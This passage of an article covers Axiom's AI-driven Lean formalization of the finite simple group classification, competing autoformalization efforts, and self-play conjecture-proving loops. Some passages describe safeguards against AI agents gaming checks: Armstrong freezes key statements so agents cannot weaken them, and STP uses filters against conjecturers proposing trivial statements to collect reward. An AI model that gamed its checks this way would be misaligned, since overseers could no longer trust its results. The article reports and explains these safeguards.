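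Using a later proof of the theorem would have brought in much more material, so Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. According to Huxiu, the mathematicians devised a new approach based on Solomon's 1976 work, and AxiomProver proved the new result that approach required. Part of the accepted argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification was wrong for forty years, although both are true.

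Axiom's founding essay went further, saying that whenever a proof is hard to formalize, the human source turns out to be wrong. The classification supports the weaker claim that formalization finds real errors. A translation can also get stuck because the prover is too weak or because someone wrote a bad definition.

### The lines that decide what Axiom proved

Lean checked all 43.1 million lines, but the meaning of the final theorem depends on far fewer. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. By mid-November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

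Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A proof counts as evidence because an error in the statement can make it false, and therefore impossible to prove. Suppose, for example, that a mistake in the definition of the sporadic group M₁₁ made it describe some other group. The real M₁₁ would still be a finite simple group, but it would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it.

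That reasoning works only for definitions that leave something out. A definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove, as "for some *n*" did with Fermat's Last Theorem. In the extreme case, a definition of "group of Lie type" that admitted every finite simple group would make the classification trivial. Such a blatant error is unlikely, but subtler ones can be ruled out only by people reading the definitions or by further theorems about them.

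*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) is a possible source of such theorems. Höhn built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in Lean and proved their sizes and that they are simple. A Lean proof that these match the groups in Tau Ceti would separately check more than half of the sporadic definitions. For the rest, a few specialists could manage to read 5,600 lines.

Other large collections have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a set of AI-translated research papers, comes with a warning that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match the originals. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is presented as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves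 only a corollary.

### The Stacks Project

Axiom's Lean version of the Stacks Project followed on November 4. Unlike the classification, which is a single theorem with an enormous proof, the Stacks Project is a reference work whose definitions and lemmas mathematicians use in other proofs. Research in algebraic geometry often relies on long chains of these results, so a prover can hardly begin without them.

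The original project gives every result a permanent four-character tag, and Axiom's library links each Lean declaration to the corresponding tag. A reader can therefore compare any Lean statement with the passage it came from, which makes the translations much easier to check but doesn't prove they are faithful.

### What remains of Axiom's lead

Hong told Madrona that Google, OpenAI and Meta had started promising work on formal mathematics and then let it lapse, which left room for a startup. By autumn 2026 that opening had largely closed. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong wrote that translating research mathematics had gone from possible to easy in six months. He used ordinary Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions, at $200 each, and a server with many processors.

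Armstrong's method resembles Axiom's on a smaller scale. One agent plans the project and directs up to twelve others. A cheap model writes much of the Lean and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. The lead agent first writes the most important statements in Lean and freezes them, so the other agents can't change them to make the proofs easier. A mistake in a frozen statement would remain, but Armstrong was translating several of his own papers, so he was well placed to notice one.

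Anthropic had already translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, before Axiom began on the classification. A researcher directed the agents, which used an internal research model and a platform designed for formalizing mathematics. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Anthropic repeated the translation in November with 1,000 agents, general-purpose tools and no human direction. Anthropic started the second run with a list of intermediate statements, the definitions they used and 47 lemmas proved in the first run.

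| Translation | Models | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Anthropic research model | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | Early Claude Fable 5.2 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |
| Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vicol | Claude and ChatGPT models | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Finite simple groups | AxiomProver | 24 days | 43.1 million |

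The classification is still the largest of these projects, and finding and repairing Walter's error took more than routine translation. But line counts exaggerate Axiom's lead, because a high count can partly reflect wordy code. Anthropic's second Fermat proof was one-seventh the length of its first.

Lean code is also less scarce than it was when Axiom began. At roughly ten tokens per line, the classification alone contains about 430 million tokens, more than forty times Hong's estimate of all the Lean code in existence. Axiom has published that code, so its competitors can learn from it too. ZenML describes Axiom's private collection of Lean proofs as a lead in time rather than a permanent advantage, and general models have now closed much of that lead. Axiom is no longer unusual in being able to translate research mathematics, though it still has its tools, its specialists and its experience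 of very large projects.

### The case against formalizing everything quickly

Avigad and colleagues, seven Lean experts who generally welcome AI, argue that translating mathematics into Lean has little value if nobody builds on the resulting code. Their first example is from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish formalizing results about packing spheres in higher dimensions that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the generated code for the eight-dimensional case, then decided that it would be easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI.

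They make a similar point about Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so checking it again added little, and they expect the 13 million lines to have little lasting use. Buzzard praised the achievement but is still formalizing a more modern proof himself. These experts think much of the benefit of formalizing mathematics comes from finding better definitions and more general arguments along the way. They fear that a rushed effort could waste millions of dollars, discourage careful work and set the field back decades.

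Their objection applies only partly to the classification. Its proof was long and scattered enough for serious errors to go unnoticed, and the list of errata that Axiom has promised will be useful even to mathematicians who never read the Lean code. But reusing 43.1 million lines would be difficult, and the experts' doubts about the Fermat code apply here too.

Axiom has not replied directly to the warning, but its Stacks Project announcement, less than three weeks later, addresses the same concern. It emphasizes clean abstractions, stable interfaces and components that other people can import, which are the right goals by the experts' own standard. The sphere-packing group learned how usable its AI-generated code was only by trying to work with it, and algebraic geometers will have to do the same with Axiom's 16 million lines.

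## Conjectures, synthetic data and the self-improvement loop

Translation can supply only theorems that somebody has already written down. Axiom also wants its system to make up problems, prove them and train on the results. Hong told Turing Post that AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry system, convinced her that this was possible, because it generated original problems in a symbolic language and then turned them into diagrams. A system that writes its own problems could also keep making them harder. This matters because, as *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) argues, a model is unlikely to learn university-level techniques by practicing only on school-level theorems.

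### One turn of the loop

Each new conjecture goes through the same process as the parity theorem. The prover looks for a proof, and a separate search looks for a counterexample. Hong described the counterexample search to Thought Economics as a sanity check. Any proof or counterexample goes into the knowledge base. If neither turns up, the conjecture stays open.

Axiom wants to train both models on the outcome, but Hong told Turing Post that when such a loop gets stuck, researchers struggle to tell whether the prover is too weak or the conjectures are bad.

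The conjecturer is harder to train than the prover. Hong told Thought Economics that a conjecture, unlike a program, can't be run to see its output. Until someone finds a proof, Lean can confirm only that the statement is well formed. Axiom's founding essay describes the conjecturer as following "intrinsic motivations", meaning rewards that come from inside the system, but Axiom has not specified those rewards.

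### The comparison with AlphaGo

Axiom describes its project as "the AlphaGo for mathematics, but with infinite branching". AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone.

Go suits self-play unusually well. A player never has more than 361 places to put a stone. Every game ends, and the rules determine the winner. The opponent is a version of the player, so the two improve at about the same rate.

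Mathematics has no fixed board, which is what Axiom means by infinite branching. The lack of a final score and an opponent is a bigger problem. The conjecturer makes a poor opponent because it could propose false statements if it were rewarded whenever the prover failed, or trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 2 if it were rewarded whenever the prover succeeded. The reward has to favor conjectures between these extremes.

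Hong calls the exchange between conjecturer and prover a "self-play loop", but her system begins with language models trained on human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. She told Turing Post that combining prose with Lean leaves more room for conjecturing, since an idea can begin as a rough thought in English. She also expects human mathematicians to keep contributing, because different things are difficult for people and machines. She therefore thinks self-play should be one part of a hybrid system.

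### Three conjectures with sixteen attempts each

Suppose the conjecturer proposes three statements and the prover makes 16 attempts at each:

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| The sum of two even numbers is even | 16 |
| The sum of any *k* odd numbers is even exactly when *k* is even | 2 |
| No fourth power is the sum of three positive fourth powers | 0 |

The even-number conjecture may be worth storing, but the prover learns little from a problem it always solves. The conjecture about *k* odd numbers is the useful one, because training can reinforce the two proofs that worked. The conjecturer should learn to propose more statements of similar difficulty.

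The fourth-power conjecture, which Leonhard Euler proposed in the eighteenth century, is false. Its smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The prover gets nothing to learn from when it fails to prove the conjecture, and the system can't determine whether the statement is false or just too hard. Fermat's Last Theorem looks similar and is true, but a modest prover would probably also fail to prove it in 16 attempts, and a search through all numbers up to 1,000 would find no counterexample to either statement.

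Sixteen failed proof attempts don't show whether a statement is false or deep. If the system discarded every such statement, it would lose Fermat's Last Theorem, but if it kept working on all of them, it could spend years trying to prove a false conjecture of Euler's. A reasonable compromise is to set these statements aside and try them again when the prover is stronger.

### A public test of the mechanism

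Dong and Ma, at Stanford, built the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), in which one language model both writes conjectures and proves them. They first trained the model to write a Mathlib theorem when given another from the same file that uses the same lemma. During self-play, the conjecturer receives a proved theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given that 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1, it proposed that (1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *xⁿ* for every whole number *n* ≥ 1.

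The prover then attempts 32 proofs of each conjecture. It does the same for the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems that serve as the system's targets. A conjecture can enter the conjecturer's training data only if at least one and at most eight (a quarter) of the prover's 32 attempts succeed. In the example above, this rule would keep only the conjecture about *k* odd numbers.

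Dong and Ma added further conditions to stop the conjecturer from gaming that rule. The proof must use the lemma given to the conjecturer, which keeps the new statement related to the old theorem. A filter removes the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, since these tend to be complicated statements with little mathematical content. Dong and Ma also weight the remaining conjectures toward the topics of the unsolved targets, so that the model doesn't keep writing variations on one inequality.

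Over 48 rounds, the model generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, using 51.3 billion tokens. It proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook statements. The previous best, 13.2%, came from a different model, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of self-play. A better baseline is expert iteration, in which a model attempts the target statements, trains on its successes and repeats, without writing any conjectures. Dong and Ma ran this from the same starting model, and their graph shows that self-play proved clearly more statements with the same number of attempts.

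The 28.5% is also more impressive than it looks, because many of the targets are false. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. They estimate that even a perfect prover would reach only 38.7% to 68.5%.

A second experiment, in the proof assistant Isabelle, helps explain why the conjectures matter. At one point the model had proved 11.4% of the targets, and only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at the rest succeeded, so expert iteration had almost no new proofs to train it on. In self-play, the prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it a steady supply of new proofs.

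In the final stage of the Lean experiment, Dong and Ma retrained the model with and without the proofs of its own conjectures, the most direct test of what those conjectures contributed. Including the proofs raised the model's scores on the miniF2F and ProofNet benchmarks by about two to three percentage points. The gain was real but modest, and STP still relied on human-written problems to guide it.

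Later work on self-play has tried to remove that reliance. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project led by researchers at Tsinghua University, a language model invents small programming tasks and solves them without any human-written examples. The model gets a larger reward for inventing a task it rarely solves, and none for one it never solves. But running the code checks every answer, so the project avoids the problem of conjectures that nobody can prove or refute.

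### Which conjectures are worth proving

Another of STP's conjectures is that dividing *xⁿ* − 1 by *x* − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The conjecturer had started from a theorem that the division is exact, so the remainder is always 0. The new statement is true and may be useful practice, but it is of no interest to mathematicians. Lean can't filter it out, because it checks only that the proof is correct.

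Selecting for difficulty doesn't solve this, because a statement can be both hard and dull. Usefulness might be a better measure. Axiom's knowledge base is meant to record which results depend on which, so the system could count how many later proofs cite a theorem. But citations would take time to accumulate, and a conjecturer could inflate the count by proposing many minor consequences of its own theorems. Hong told Turing Post that research depends on theory building, which includes introducing concepts that make later theorems easier to prove. She said the field had no benchmarks for theory building.

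Axiom's discovery tools avoid the problem by letting people decide what counts as good. PatternBoost, which generates candidate objects and trains on the best of them, needs a score for each candidate. One of Axiom's examples is finding the largest graph with no four-cycle. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a four-cycle is a closed loop of four lines through four different points. The score can be the number of lines, with graphs that contain a four-cycle excluded. For five points, the best possible score is six, from two triangles that share a corner. With many more points, there are far too many graphs to check, so PatternBoost looks for features the best candidates share.

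Int2Int is an open-source framework for training models that translate a problem directly into its solution. Training requires many solved problems, which Axiom's researchers often make by working backward from solution to problem. For example, integrating a complicated function is hard, but it is easy to pick a function, differentiate it and record the pair as a solved integration problem. Members of Axiom's team used the same method to train a model that finds Lyapunov functions, which show that a changing system, such as a set of orbiting bodies, stays stable. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced these functions in 1892, and there is still no known general way to find them.

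These tools can also suggest conjectures. Axiom reports that models trained on elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, point to unknown relationships between whether successive coefficients are odd or even. But a person still has to turn such a pattern into a precise statement. According to Hong, this was also true of earlier work by Axiom's François Charton, in which the machine produced the examples and mathematicians studied them and formulated the conjectures.

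### Proofs of results already known

A system that searches for new theorems also has to know which theorems are already known. Lean can't help with this, because most of the mathematical literature isn't in Lean. Axiom has run into this problem at least twice.

The first case involved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. In late 2025, press reports credited Axiom with solving two that had been open for decades, numbers 124 and 481. The mathematician John Baez repeated the story, then corrected it because Axiom's competitor Harmonic had solved Erdős problems with AI first. Latent Space later called the episode a "debacle".

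In a Lean forum discussion of an AI solution to an Erdős problem (Nguyễn and Buzzard, November 2025), Buzzard wanted people to check, before celebrating, that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem. The research group Epoch AI points out that a model's training data may include an earlier solution. If so, the model may have reproduced an existing argument instead of finding one.

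The second case is clearer, because Axiom's own paper documents it. *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) studies square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. For example, 6 is square-free, but 12 is not, because it is divisible by 4. A square-free number is a dead end if appending every possible digit, one at a time, always produces a number that isn't square-free. One example is 231,546,210,170,694,222. Appending a 0 makes it divisible by 4, appending a 1 makes it divisible by 121, and appending any of the other eight digits also makes it divisible by a square larger than 1.

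A 2024 paper treated the ten longer numbers as independent random events and predicted about one dead end in every 19,000 numbers. Given the problem in ordinary language, AxiomProver found an exact formula, wrote the formal statement and proved it in Lean. Dead ends are about 40,000 times rarer than predicted, roughly one in 760 million. The random model fails because the square of any prime from 7 upward can rule out at most one of the ten digits, so a dead end occurs only when many different squares rule out digits for the same number.

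After the paper appeared online, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told its authors that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. They had assumed that the 2024 paper, which doesn't cite Mirsky, reflected what was known. They wrote in an update that the Lean proof still stands but they will not submit the paper to a journal. The work is still good evidence that AxiomProver can work out an answer as well as prove one, but not that it found anything new.

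### Who chose the problems in 2026

Most of Axiom's problems have come from mathematicians. Hong told Madrona about a professor in Germany who emailed a question at 10 a.m. and had a complete Lean proof four hours later. Axios reported that the papers five journals had accepted by May also began with problems from researchers.

One of AxiomProver's early proofs was of a formula that the geometers Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron needed but could not prove. Chen met Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, at a conference, and AxiomProver had a proof by the next morning, according to an independent set of notes titled *AxiomProver*. People chose the problem, but AxiomProver came up with the key idea, a link to Jacobi symbols (a nineteenth-century tool for studying remainders) that the mathematicians had missed.

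AxiomProver had more freedom in October, with a result on the Collatz conjecture. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. ProofAtlas, the AI research platform that published his result, gives the limit on the number of steps as 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number. The number 5 reaches 1 in five steps, within its limit of 16, but 27 takes 111 steps, well over its limit of 34.

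Axiom asked AxiomProver to formalize Mazur's theorem and improve it. According to Axiom Math, the system developed the improvement by itself, with better bounds on the proportion and on where the result starts to apply. This is the closest Axiom has publicly come to a working conjecturer, because nobody gave the system the exact statement of the better theorem. But people chose the topic and the direction, and sharpening a known bound is a much narrower task than deciding what to study.

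Axiom's most prominent theorem also began with other people's work. The Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Dedekind zeta functions do the same for larger number systems, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are fractions.

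Axiom had been working on these functions before Alpöge's announcement. In October, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) proved that none of them has a zero in a strip 1/6000 wide next to the edge of the region where zeros can occur. Later work at Axiom widened the strip to 1/32. Thorner followed a strategy from recent research on Artin's primitive root conjecture, and AxiomProver generated the proofs. The day after Axiom's result, the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava used it to make major progress on Artin's conjecture, which is good evidence that the theorem was worth proving.

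Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) showed that all the relevant zeros lie on the line for a large class of number systems. In a totally real field, such as the example with √2, the numbers stay real when each square root or other algebraic root is replaced by its alternatives. The proof extends Alpöge and Claude's method and uses Axiom's 1/32 strip. It relies on three published results, and Axiom formalized in Lean the steps from those results to the theorem. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

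凤凰网's *Claude攻克黎曼猜想9天后，中国00后女生创办的AI公司再获新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Axiom plans a Lean proof that doesn't assume the three results. Axiom also announced a new route to a theorem that Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s, and Hong said it came from the company's earlier work formalizing the Weil conjectures. Axiom hopes its knowledge base will allow this kind of reuse.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the main idea |
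|---|---|---|
| Chen and Gendron's formula | Chen and Gendron | AxiomProver |
| Dead ends | Axiom, from a 2024 paper | AxiomProver, but Mirsky had the result in 1947 |
| Collatz refinement | Axiom, from Mazur's theorem | Mazur, then AxiomProver for the improvement |
| Zero-free strip | Thorner | Researchers on Artin's conjecture |
| Extended Riemann hypothesis, totally real fields | Axiom | Alpöge and Claude, with Axiom's extension |

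### Measuring self-improvement

Axiom has apparently published no measurement of a model improving by training on its own output. AxiomProver achieved more in autumn 2026 than it had at the Putnam, but between the two, general language models also improved a great deal and far more mathematics became available in Lean. Either change could account for much of the progress.

Axiom could find out by adapting Dong and Ma's retraining experiment. Starting from the same saved copy of its prover, it could train one version on proofs of the system's own conjectures and another on human-posed problems alone, with the same computing budget for each. Both would then attempt new problems. Repeating the comparison over several rounds would show whether the gains grow, as Axiom expects, or level off once the conjecturer stops producing useful conjectures.
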